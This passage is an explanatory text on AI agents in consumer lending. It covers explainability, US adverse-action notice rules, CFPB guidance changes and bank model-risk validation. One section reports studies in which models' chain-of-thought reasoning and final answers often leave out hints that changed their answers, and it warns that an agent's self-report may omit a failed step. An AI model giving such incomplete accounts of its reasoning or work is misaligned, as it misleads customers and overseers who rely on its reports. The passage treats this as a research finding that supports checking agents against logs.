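A draft from the Financial Stability Board distinguishes global from local explainability. For a credit-scoring model, a global explanation gives the main drivers of scores across all borrowers, and a local one gives the drivers for one borrower. For an agent, a global explanation describes its typical execution patterns and common decision pathways, and a local one traces the reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate decisions that led to a particular outcome. According to the draft, firms are still developing ways to do this.

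The advice is sound, but it changes what "local explanation" means. An explanation of a score ranks causes by size, whereas a trace lists events in order. If only one step in a trace of 60 made a difference to the customer, the order of the steps will not reveal which one. The lender can try to fill the gap in three ways:

| Substitute | What it is best at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Showing what the agent did, and when | Does not show which steps mattered |
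| The model's written reasoning | Suggesting why it took a step | May omit what actually influenced it |
| Re-running the task with one fact changed | Testing what would have changed the outcome | Results vary, and the original conditions are hard to restore |

A log is the most dependable of these for its limited purpose, provided that ordinary software, not the agent, records each action as it happens. The cardholder's log would show the message, the six-hour wait and the cut. It would also show that the agent had opened the note about the new job, but not whether the note affected the decision. Logs are also useful as evidence in later disputes, but a customer who wants an explanation needs someone to select and interpret the entries.

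### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, seems to provide the explanation that a log lacks. Researchers call it faithful if it accurately describes what influenced the answer or action.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a lender should not assume that a detailed explanation is an honest one.

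Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed the answer. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to size. These results are weak evidence of progress since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1, which was in both tests, scored 39% in the old one and 74.8% in the new one. Young attributes that difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

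The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. For hints that cited a professor, a method that relied first on keywords counted 97.3% of cases as acknowledgements, while an AI judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted 53.9%. Reasoning can mention a fact without admitting reliance on it. The card agent's reasoning could likewise mention the customer's new job, and a reader might assume that the agent had weighed it.

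It also matters whether the lender reads the agent's reasoning or only its final answer. In a rougher keyword comparison, Young found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the information in their answers. That may be too strong, since nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Even so, if a lender has its agent summarise each case for the customer, the summary may omit something that influenced the decision. Reading the full reasoning would help but would not catch everything. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) found that in 11.8% of cases neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

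Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests are too harsh. Any short explanation of a complicated computation has to leave things out, they say, so a missing hint may show that the reasoning is incomplete rather than false. In one test on small models, they replaced reasoning that never mentioned the hint with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, which suggests that the answers depended partly on that reasoning. They also sampled many explanations for each question. With a professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely helped with some other kinds of hint.

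This is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning altogether, but it does little to help the card lender, because the customer receives one letter, not 16. If that letter leaves out the fact that decided the case, the customer cannot contest that fact, whether the reasoning was false or just incomplete.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions, so their percentages do not apply to an agent that manages card accounts. An agent's report on its own work could still omit something important, such as a failed request.

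An omission like this could be decisive for the cardholder, because "the customer's new job could not be confirmed" suggests a problem with the customer when the check failed because the payroll service timed out. A lender can guard against this by comparing the agent's explanation with the log, which should show the failed request.

The Financial Stability Board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" from its final guidance in October and instead warned that "AI agents do not reason like humans", The Express Tribune reports. If the lender asks the agent why it cut the limit, the answer may be fluent, but the lender should still check it.

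### Re-running the task with one fact changed

The lender can test a claim about causes directly by re-running the agent on the same case, this time with the payroll service confirming the job, and checking whether the limit still falls. This is close to the counterfactual that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested for profiling.

One re-run is enough for a scoring model, but an agent may act differently each time. The Financial Stability Board notes that small changes in the wording of a prompt can significantly change a language model's output. The lender therefore has to re-run each version of the case many times and compare how often the agent cuts the limit. Suppose the agent cuts it in 90 of 100 re-runs of the original case, but in 40 of 100 with the job confirmed. The lender can then tell the customer that the agent probably would not have cut the limit if the check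 had worked, though it can't say so with certainty.

A single re-run could easily mislead the lender. If the lender changed only an irrelevant detail, such as the spelling of a street name, the agent would still leave the limit alone about 10% of the time, and the lender might conclude that the spelling had decided the case. A harder problem is that if the agent sometimes leaves a customer's limit alone and sometimes doesn't, on identical facts, then part of the outcome was chance, and no fact about the customer explains that part.

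The conditions are also difficult to restore. The lender needs the same version of the model, the same instructions, and the records and tool replies as they stood that night. It also has to disconnect the agent from live accounts so that the test does not send the customer another 100 messages. If the changed fact leads the agent to consult a service it did not contact originally, someone must make up the reply because none was recorded. Running 200 tests for each of 20,000 daily actions would mean four million runs a day, so the lender would have to reserve this method for disputed cases and samples.

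### A record of what happened and a reason for it

Even a perfect reconstruction would establish only what caused the credit cut. The deciding cause might be that the customer did not reply within six hours, but that is a poor reason to reduce someone's credit when the message arrived at 2 a.m. Someone at the lender has to judge whether the cause justifies the outcome, based on the lender's policy, the law and ordinary fairness.

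An explanation written after a decision can be plausible but wrong, which makes the mistake hard to spot. If an AI agent lowers a customer's credit limit, an employee drafting a letter the next day might look through the file and write that a late car payment had raised the risk of default. But if the agent had reacted to pharmacy bills in the transaction history, the letter would give the wrong reason. It would fail to describe the principles "actually applied", which the GDPR requires, and it would hide the use of sensitive data from the customer, who has the most cause to object.

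Human decision-makers also give reasons that were not what led them to a decision. An underwriter who nearly always followed the score could still type two plausible reasons afterwards. A lender that uses an agent can produce such reasons automatically for every customer, and they may read better than the underwriter's.

A lender can reduce the problem by letting the agent gather information but having a fixed rule decide whether to lower a customer's limit. The Financial Stability Board similarly suggests that where other controls cannot contain the risk from a system that is hard to explain, a firm should consider a more explainable one, even if it performs less well or is not AI. The lender's rule might lower a limit only when the score is below 690 and the customer has had three working days to answer an offer. The letter could then state the rule, the score and the date of the offer,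 and the lender could work out exactly what would have changed the result. But if the agent had failed to retrieve an important record, the rule would have run on incomplete facts, and the lender would still need the log to find that out.

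## Adverse-action notices in US credit

If the cardholder lives in the United States, federal law determines whether the lender must send a letter about the lower limit and what reasons it must give. The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating. A lender that takes "adverse action", such as refusing an application or cutting one customer's limit, must give its principal reasons. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve in 2011.

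*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a Federal Reserve explainer in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes a 1976 Senate report that gave two purposes for requiring lenders to explain their decisions. The requirement would make lenders less likely to discriminate, and it would show rejected applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient". Both purposes apply equally when software decides. The definition of adverse action does not mention a human decision-maker, so the lender owes the same notice whether an underwriter or an AI agent cuts a credit limit.

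The agent makes the duty harder to carry out. An underwriter who lowers a credit limit knows that the lender must send a notice and roughly what to put in it. When an agent makes the changes, the lender has to identify which of its 20,000 daily actions require a notice, and then find out why the agent took them.

### When a conversation becomes an application

Section 1002.2 of Regulation B defines an application as an oral or written request for credit that follows the lender's procedures for that type of credit. Spending within an existing limit is not an application. But an "applicant" includes anyone who has already received credit, so the rules protect the cardholder even though they have not asked for anything.

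A lender's procedures include its actual practices as well as its stated ones. Suppose the card lender's website tells people to apply through an online form, but the agent sometimes assesses them in a chat window. Requests in the chat may then count as applications, even though no manager decided to accept them there.

Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, an inquiry becomes an application when a lender evaluates information about a person, decides to decline the request and tells them so. This depends on how the lender responds, whatever words the person used. For example, a loan officer who hears a caller's income and explains the general lending policy has only answered an inquiry, but if the officer tells the caller that they would not qualify, the lender has refused an application.

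### What counts as adverse action

Regulation B lists three kinds of adverse action and five exclusions. If an action fits both lists, the exclusion applies.

| Adverse action | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Refusing credit in substantially the amount or on the terms requested, unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer | A change in terms that the customer expressly agreed to |
| Closing an account or making its terms worse, unless the change affects all or nearly all of a class of accounts | Action connected with inactivity, default or delinquency on that account |
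| Refusing a requested increase in credit | Declining a purchase at the till, unless this amounts to closing the account, worsening its terms or refusing a requested increase |
| | Refusing credit that the law forbids the lender to extend |
| | Refusing a type of credit that the lender does not offer |

The overnight cut from $8,000 to $6,000 is an unfavourable change to one customer's account. The customer was late on a car loan from another company, but the exclusion for delinquency covers only the account on which the lender acts, so it does not apply to the card lender's cut.

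Refusing a purchase that exceeds the credit limit is not adverse action, so the lender owes the customer no notice for declining the payment at the garage. It does owe notice for cutting the limit half an hour earlier, which the customer did not see.

Regulation B's definition of adverse action works better for harm that builds up in small steps because, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it sets no minimum size for an unfavourable change. Each of the four $300 cuts on successive Fridays is therefore adverse action, and the customer should receive notice of all four.

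Personalised treatment also makes more of a lender's actions count as adverse action. A lender that lowered every limit on one type of card by 10% could argue that the change affected a whole class of accounts. It could not argue this if an agent chose the customers one by one. A lender also cannot easily define a class to suit itself, because the commentary treats closing only the accounts with low limits as adverse action.

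An agent can make more use of the exclusion for agreed changes. It could message thousands of customers with an offer to spread their balance over a year in return for a lower credit limit. A customer who expressly accepts has agreed to the change, so the lender does not have to send a notice or give reasons. Silence is not express agreement, so a customer who does not reply keeps the right to a notice. A customer who taps "accept" without noticing the lower limit might lose that right.

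### The deadlines

CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets four deadlines:

| Event | When the lender must notify the person |
|---|---|
| A completed application arrives | Within 30 days of receiving it |
| The lender refuses an incomplete application | Within 30 days of refusing, unless it sends a notice about the missing information |
| The lender takes adverse action on an existing account | Within 30 days of the action |
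| The applicant does not accept a counteroffer | Within 90 days of the counteroffer |

For consumer credit, the notice must be in writing. It must describe the action, name the lender and the federal agency that supervises it, and state the ban on discrimination. The lender can give its reasons in the same letter or tell the customer that they may ask for them. If the customer asks within 60 days, the lender must provide the reasons within 30 days of the request.

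Together, these periods can last 120 days. If the agent cuts the limit on 3 March, the lender can send the letter as late as 2 April. The customer can then ask for reasons until 1 June, and the lender has until 1 July to reply. An underwriter's typed reasons would still be in the file by then, but the agent's model may have changed, which would make a re-run unreliable. A lender that uses an agent should therefore record the reasons on the day of the action, even if it plans to send them only on request.

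The 30-day notice period also does little to protect the customer from immediate harm. Regulation B requires notice after adverse action on an existing account, so the lender can comply fully even if the customer first learns of the credit limit cut when their card is declined. This was also true when an underwriter made the cut, though that letter went out the same afternoon.

### Finding the principal reasons

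The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones. Under Section 1002.9, a lender cannot just cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

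For the overnight cut, an adequate statement might be:

> We lowered your limit because a credit bureau reported a late payment on your car loan, and because your card balance had risen to 74% of your limit.

This would be inadequate:

> We lowered your limit because your account no longer meets our internal risk standards.

The adequate version of the notice includes more than US law requires. A lender does not need to explain how or why a factor counted against a customer, or what would have changed the outcome, so "late payment on another loan" and "balance relative to limit" would probably be enough. With only those reasons, the customer would learn less than under the GDPR.

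For a scoring model, the commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the person's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for everyone. The table applies both methods to the additive scoring model from the previous section, with invented averages:

| Factor | Points this customer lost | Average loss, people who barely passed | Average loss, everyone |
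|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Balance | 74 | 52 | 30 |

The customer lost 27 more points for the late payment and 22 more for the balance than people who barely passed. Compared with everyone, the gaps are 36 and 44, so the balance becomes the main reason. Both methods are acceptable. With two factors, the lender would list both, but with 30 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of method could decide which reasons the customer sees.

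An agent that reads files and exchanges messages does not fit this procedure, because it does not assign points to factors. Regulation B treats any system for evaluating creditworthiness as "judgmental" unless it is a statistically sound scoring system, which a lender must develop from data on past applicants and periodically revalidate. An agent built on a language model would probably be judgmental. For judgmental systems, the commentary requires the lender to give reasons based on the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but there is no such person when the agent makes the decision.

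A lender would have a weak case for claiming that it therefore has no reasons to give, because the more general rule refers to factors considered by the creditor, which is the company. The sensible reading is that the lender must report what the agent relied on. A list of every record the agent opened would not identify the principal reasons.

The card lender's agent also uses a score as one of several inputs. The commentary covers a similar arrangement, in which an application scores in a grey band and an employee then refuses it on judgement. The reasons must come from both stages. By analogy, if the score of 641 prompted the agent to read the file and it then cut the limit, the letter should cover the factors that lowered the score and whatever in the file contributed to the decision.

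Some of those factors may be awkward to report. If the cut depended on the customer's silence, an accurate reason would be "no reply within six hours to an offer we sent at 2:10 a.m." The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, so it would have to disclose this one. The agent's account may omit such a reason, so someone has to check the letter against the log.

Notice failures were common before lenders had AI agents. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* lists breaches of the notice rules among the violations examiners found most often at the state-chartered banks the Federal Reserve supervises. Software could prevent some of these breaches by sending every letter on time, but it could also put the same wrong reason in thousands of letters before anyone complained.

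### The separate credit-report notice

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires another notice when a company uses a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file, in taking adverse action. The agent started work on the cardholder's account because of the bureau's update, so this notice is due. It must name the bureau, give its contact details and tell the customer that they can get a free copy of their file if they ask within 60 days. The customer can then check whether the car payment was late.

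Under the FCRA, a lender that used a credit score must disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The FCRA does not require a statement of reasons for the lender's action, as ECOA does. According to the commentary, disclosing the score factors does not satisfy ECOA's requirement, since a lender may cut a limit for reasons that have little to do with the score.

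The FCRA notice also applies outside credit, in areas such as employment, insurance, rental housing and bank accounts. Its weakness there is that the duty to send it depends on where the information came from. A landlord owes a tenant a notice if it rejects them because of a screening company's report, but not if it relies only on its own records. An agent complicates this because it chooses its sources case by case and might buy a report on one applicant but not on the next. The company must therefore record which sources the agent used each time.

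### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender could not excuse missing reasons by saying that its technology was too complicated to understand. Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2023) concluded that a lender could not excuse an inaccurate reason by saying that it came from the CFPB's sample form, even when none of the reasons listed there was accurate.

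The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, including a 2022 advisory opinion on unfavourable changes to existing accounts. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It also planned to limit its own enforcement to what statutes require. The bureau criticised many of the documents for going beyond the law, but did not say this about the two circulars specifically.

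The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the statute and Regulation B. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from the trade body America's Credit Unions, notes that such guidance never carried the weight of law. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group for low-income consumers, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025). Lenders no longer have a clear official statement about algorithms, and customers may have lost a regulator that would act on one.

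The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), rewrites the provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but leaves the notice requirements in section 1002.9 unchanged. Its effective date is 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

Disparate impact means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. Regulation B had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977, but it now states that ECOA does not cover them. A lender still may not use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or sex with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people. This focus on intention suits a human who designs a policy. However, an agent could come to rely on a pattern in spending data that closely tracks race without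 anyone at the lender intending or knowing it, and the affected customers would struggle to show a violation under the new text.

Opponents are challenging the amendments in court. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington on 27 May, argues that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" is the same wording the Supreme Court relied on to find disparate-impact liability in employment law. The CFPB replies that ECOA lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents them. A decision either way would not directly affect the notice rules, but it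 would affect what customers can do with the reasons they receive.

### Four actions by the card lender's agent

The table applies ECOA and Regulation B to four things the agent might do in one night.

| Action | Is a notice due? | What starts the clock | Where the reasons come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts one customer's limit | Yes | The moment the limit falls | The scored factors, plus whatever the agent relied on in the file |
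| Closes an account that is behind on its payments | No, if the account is delinquent at that moment | Nothing, unless the delinquency is already over | If a notice is due, the past delinquency and any other main factor |
| Steers a would-be applicant away in a chat | Yes, if it evaluates and declines the person | Receipt of the request if it is complete; otherwise the refusal | The facts in the chat that led to the refusal |
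| Freezes an account for suspected fraud | Usually not for a declined purchase; unclear for a long freeze; generally yes for a closure | The closure, or the point at which the freeze becomes a change in terms | The transactions that raised suspicion |

The limit cut is the easiest to recognise because it changes a number in the account system. The lender should have that system start the countdown to the notice deadline and create a task to send a letter after every reduction, so that the lender does not have to rely on the agent to recognise adverse action.

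Timing matters more for the delinquent account, because the commentary generally requires a notice if the lender acts because of a past delinquency rather than a current one. Suppose a customer's overdue payment arrives at 1 a.m., and the agent closes the account at 2:10 a.m. using the previous day's data. The account was no longer delinquent, so the lender probably owes a notice. It might not send one, because its records at the time showed that the exclusion applied.

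A refusal in a chat is the hardest to detect. Someone might type, "I went bankrupt last year. Would I get your card?" An agent that replies, "You wouldn't be approved with a recent bankruptcy," has refused an application, whereas one that says the lender looks at income, debts and credit history, and links to the form, has answered an inquiry. The commentary gives almost the same example for a mortgage. After a refusal, the lender needs the person's name and address to send a written notice, and an anonymous chat may contain neither. For telephone applications, the commentary requires the lender to ask for those details, but the lender no longer has to send the notice if the applicant refuses to give them. A lender could sensibly do the same in a chat.

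Much steering would involve no refusal. The agent might say that many people in this situation prefer a prepaid card, or give slower and vaguer answers until the person leaves. If it never communicates a decision to decline, the lender probably owes no notice, even though the person gets no credit.

The rule against discouragement covers some of these conversations. Since July it has prohibited statements that a lender knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic, such as age or religion. Telling someone not to bother applying after they mention that they are retired is still a listed violation. The old test was broader and covered any statement that would discourage a reasonable person on such a basis. The new rule defines statements as words or images, so it would be hard to apply to slow replies. Because the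 lender has transcripts of all the agent's chats, the phrase "should know" gives it a reason to read samples of them.

### Freezes and closures

Regulation B was not written for account freezes and sets no number of days after which a freeze becomes adverse action. Declining a card purchase because the circumstances suggest fraud is not adverse action. A freeze blocks every purchase until someone lifts it, so a freeze of an hour is little more than a series of declined purchases. After three weeks, however, the customer has in effect lost the account, and a court might well regard that as a termination or an unfavourable change in terms.

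Frozen bank accounts fall further outside these rules. ECOA does not apply to a checking account without an overdraft, because the account involves no credit. The holder may get an FCRA notice, but only if the bank used a consumer report, and banks usually detect fraud from their own transaction data.

NCLC (2026) describes the consequences in a letter to Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had wrongly frozen or closed between 2011 and 2016, largely because of an automated fraud detection system. The letter also reports that the number of consumers complaining to the CFPB about closed accounts has more than doubled since 2017, and that some people could not pay for food or rent while they waited.

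Banks often refuse to give a reason because of suspicious activity reports, the confidential reports they file with the government about possible financial crime. A bank may not reveal that it has filed one. NCLC argues that banks wrongly treat this rule as a ban on explaining anything, and that they could still describe the transactions that worried them.

It also cites figures from the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group. A sample of the largest banks reviewed about 16 million alerts, filed some 640,000 reports and heard back from law enforcement about a median of 4% of those reports. The institute infers that 90–95% of the people reported were probably innocent, but this inference is too strong because police may have other reasons for not responding. The share of alerts that led to a report, only about 4%, is more useful. These alerts come from monitoring for money laundering and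 similar crimes, so the share may differ for card fraud. But an agent that froze an account at every alert would freeze many accounts that the banks' reviewers would have left alone.

### Proposals to widen the duty

NCLC sent its letter on 14 August 2026 in response to questions from the committee's Democrats about AI in finance. It wants Congress to preserve ECOA's standard for credit and extend something similar to other important financial and housing decisions. Its main proposals are:

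- People would learn when a company used an AI model in an adverse action, receive the specific reasons and have a right to dispute them.
- Landlords and banks would have to explain adverse decisions even if they had not used a consumer report.
- Consumers could sue over a missing FCRA notice. Many courts have read amendments from 2003 as taking that right away.
- Regulators would tell banks what they may reveal about a freeze, and expect clear procedures for returning people's money quickly.

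The proposal for landlords and banks would do most to close the gap that agents create, because the duty would depend on the effect on the person instead of the source of the data. A right to dispute would also go beyond ECOA. The cardholder has a right to learn why the limit fell, but Regulation B's notice rules do not require the lender to reconsider.

For frozen bank accounts, NCLC also suggests using the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which sets deadlines for banks to investigate errors in electronic payments. NCLC argues that a payment blocked by a mistaken freeze is such an error, because the bank transferred zero instead of the amount requested. This argument is ingenious but uncertain, and NCLC acknowledges that banks do not seem to accept it. It also does not cover money from cheques and many wire transfers, unless the customer tries to move that money electronically and fails.

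The letter raises a newer question about customers who use their own agents. Regulation B treats a written notice as given once the lender delivers or mails it to the customer's last known address. If a customer's agent opens and files the notice without telling the customer, the lender may still have complied. NCLC asks Congress to watch how courts apply disclosure rules in such cases but doesn't propose a specific answer.

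One argument against further duties is the cost of compliance. When the CFPB withdrew its guidance in 2025, it argued that it had given too little attention to compliance burdens and that its enforcement overlapped with the work of other federal and state regulators. FedFin, a financial policy consultancy, complained in June 2022 that the CFPB had issued a sweeping rule through a circular, without public comment, and had made lenders responsible for thorough notices even when a third party did the underwriting.

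The procedural complaint is reasonable, but it supports acting through Congress or formal rulemaking, which NCLC now asks for. The cost argument is weaker for credit. For about fifty years, lenders have had to give reasons, the standard is lenient, and a lender that rents an agent can require usable reasons in the contract. The lender also needs to know why the agent cut a credit limit to tell whether the cut was a mistake.

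Cost and risk are greater concerns in fraud cases. A detailed explanation could teach a thief how to avoid detection, and NCLC accepts that banks must sometimes act quickly on imperfect information. A narrower duty would address most of these concerns. The bank could tell the customer about the freeze the same day, say what would lift it and commit to a deadline for deciding, without explaining how it detected the problem. An innocent customer who cannot pay the rent needs the money more urgently than a full explanation.

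## Model validation and independent challenge in banks

A notice covers one decision about one customer and usually arrives after the decision has taken effect. Banks can also catch mistakes earlier, and for thousands of customers at once, through model risk management. This means testing, approving, monitoring and documenting the models they rely on. US supervisors developed it for models that produce numbers, such as the card lender's credit score, and in April 2026 they expressly excluded AI agents. We assume from here on that the card lender is a large national bank.

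### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, commonly known by its Federal Reserve reference number, SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis and banks' earlier reliance on models that underestimated how much losses would move together in a crash. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026.

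Under SR 11-7, a model was a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps that phrase but narrows the definition. The method must now be "complex", and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that mathematical theories no longer count. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The card lender's scoring model still qualifies, but a fixed rule that cuts a cardholder's credit limit whenever the score falls below 690 probably does not.

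SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 both tie model risk to what people do with a model's output. SR 26-2 defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which may result from "decisions made based on model output". An accurate model can therefore be risky if a bank misuses it. SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general, while SR 26-2 refers only to financial ones, so a customer's declined card now matters mainly if it costs the bank money.

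The new guidance is also less strict. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against legal violations, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poorly managed model risk.

### How a bank checks a credit score

Validation has three parts in SR 26-2, much as it did in SR 11-7:

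| Part | What the validator does | At the card lender |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examines the model's design, assumptions, data and early tests | Asks why a late payment costs 45 points |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares the model's outputs with what later happened | Counts defaults among 1,000 accounts that the model gave a 4% chance of default |
| Ongoing monitoring | Checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change | Repeats the count after unemployment rises |

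Back-testing compares a model's earlier estimates with later results. If a model predicted about 40 defaults among 1,000 accounts and 70 default, it has probably underestimated the risk, and the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it.

Finding a problem in a model is useful only if someone has to respond to it. The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need technical skill, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to force a change. A validator lacks independence if they work for the manager whose bonus depends on the scoring model, and lacks standing if that manager can ignore their reports.

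Validation differs from the underwriter's review of a proposed limit cut because the validator can have the bank change or withdraw the system that proposes all the cuts, rather than just stop one of them.

### What footnote 3 leaves out

The agencies state in a four-sentence footnote that generative AI and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and "not within the scope of this guidance". For anything the guidance does not cover, they say a bank's existing risk management practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". The principles do apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models and non-generative, non-agentic AI models".

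So the card lender still has to control its agent, but it must work out which controls are appropriate without any examples from the footnote.

The guidance covers the lender's scoring model, even if the model uses machine learning, but not the agent that reads the score. In practice, the two are hard to separate. SR 26-2 recommends extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. The lender built the score for an underwriter who weighed it against a file, and an agent now acts on it within seconds. A validator could reasonably treat that as a new use of the model and examine how the agent handles the score, but it would be a stretch to examine the agent's messages to customers on the same grounds.

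The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to gather comments, sometimes before writing new guidance. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Before language models could run card accounts, the agencies had asked banks once about governance and controls for AI, in a March 2021 request reported in ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021).

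### Wider definitions in Canada and the UK

Canada and the UK define models more broadly in their guidance. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023.

| | US SR 26-2 | Canada's OSFI E-23 | UK's SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
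| Start date | 17 April 2026 | 1 May 2027 | 17 May 2024 |
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Banks, building societies and large investment firms with approval to use internal models for capital requirements |
| What a model produces | Quantitative estimates | Results of any kind | Quantitative or qualitative output |
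| AI | Covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic | Names AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model | Has no exclusion for generative or agentic AI |

Under E-23, the card lender's agent would probably count as a model, because it applies AI methods to input data and generates results. The UK's SS1/23 is less explicit. It does not single out agents, but text output alone does not exclude a language model from its definition. The UK regulator also asks firms to consider applying relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. SR 26-2 leaves these methods out.

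Under a broad definition of "model", the bank has to validate the agent. The usual validation methods are poorly suited to agents, so the validator has to work out how to do it.

### Results that the agent helps to cause

A back-test compares an estimate with a later event. The only estimate in the agent's overnight work on the cardholder's account was the score of 641, which came from the scoring model. The agent itself chose which records to read, when to send the offer, how long to wait and how far to cut the limit. A back-test can use defaults to show that a 4% estimate was too low, but it can't show in the same way that a six-hour wait was too short.

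The validator could instead check whether customers whose limits the agent cut went on to default. But cutting the limit changes the customer's position. This customer owed $5,900, which was 74% of the old limit and is 98% of the new one. In the simple additive scoring model used earlier, the cut itself lowers the score:

before the cut: 760 − 45 − 74 = 641

after the cut: 760 − 45 − 98 = 617

The customer's score has fallen another 24 points without the customer doing anything. The next night, the agent finds an account that looks riskier and may act again. A validator who saw scores falling after the agent's cuts could wrongly conclude that the agent had picked the right customers. The cut might also cause a default, if the customer cannot repair the car and misses work, or it might prevent the bank from losing another $2,000. The default rate alone cannot separate these effects.

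An underwriter's cut would have distorted the score in the same way, but the agent makes the problem worse because it can reassess every account each night, long before anyone knows how the last round of cuts turned out. The lender could get a more reliable answer by randomly exempting 5% of the customers whose limits the agent proposes to cut, then comparing their default rate with that of the customers whose limits were cut. This would mean accepting some extra losses and waiting months for the results, and a vendor might replace the language model inside the agent in the meantime.

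### Errors over a 20-step task

Agents also chain together many steps that a validator might test separately. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time:

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

The agent completes about 82% of these tasks without an error, although a 99% success rate would look good for any single step. The table extends the calculation to 20,000 tasks a day.

| Each step correct | Tasks with no error | Tasks with at least one error, per day |
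|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | About 3,640 |
| 99.9% | 98% | About 400 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | About 40 |

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so an error at one does not change the chance of an error at another. Real errors probably cluster in difficult files, which would leave more files free of errors. If the steps always failed together, 99% of tasks would be free of errors. Independence is close to the worst case, because 20 steps that each fail in 1% of tasks can cause errors in at most 20% of tasks, leaving at least 80% free of errors.

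The calculation also assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. An agent that opens the wrong account may detect the wrong name and go back, and many errors don't affect the customer. The lender should therefore test whole tasks and record which errors reached a customer, since multiplying the success rates from 20 component tests could give a figure far from the actual success rate.

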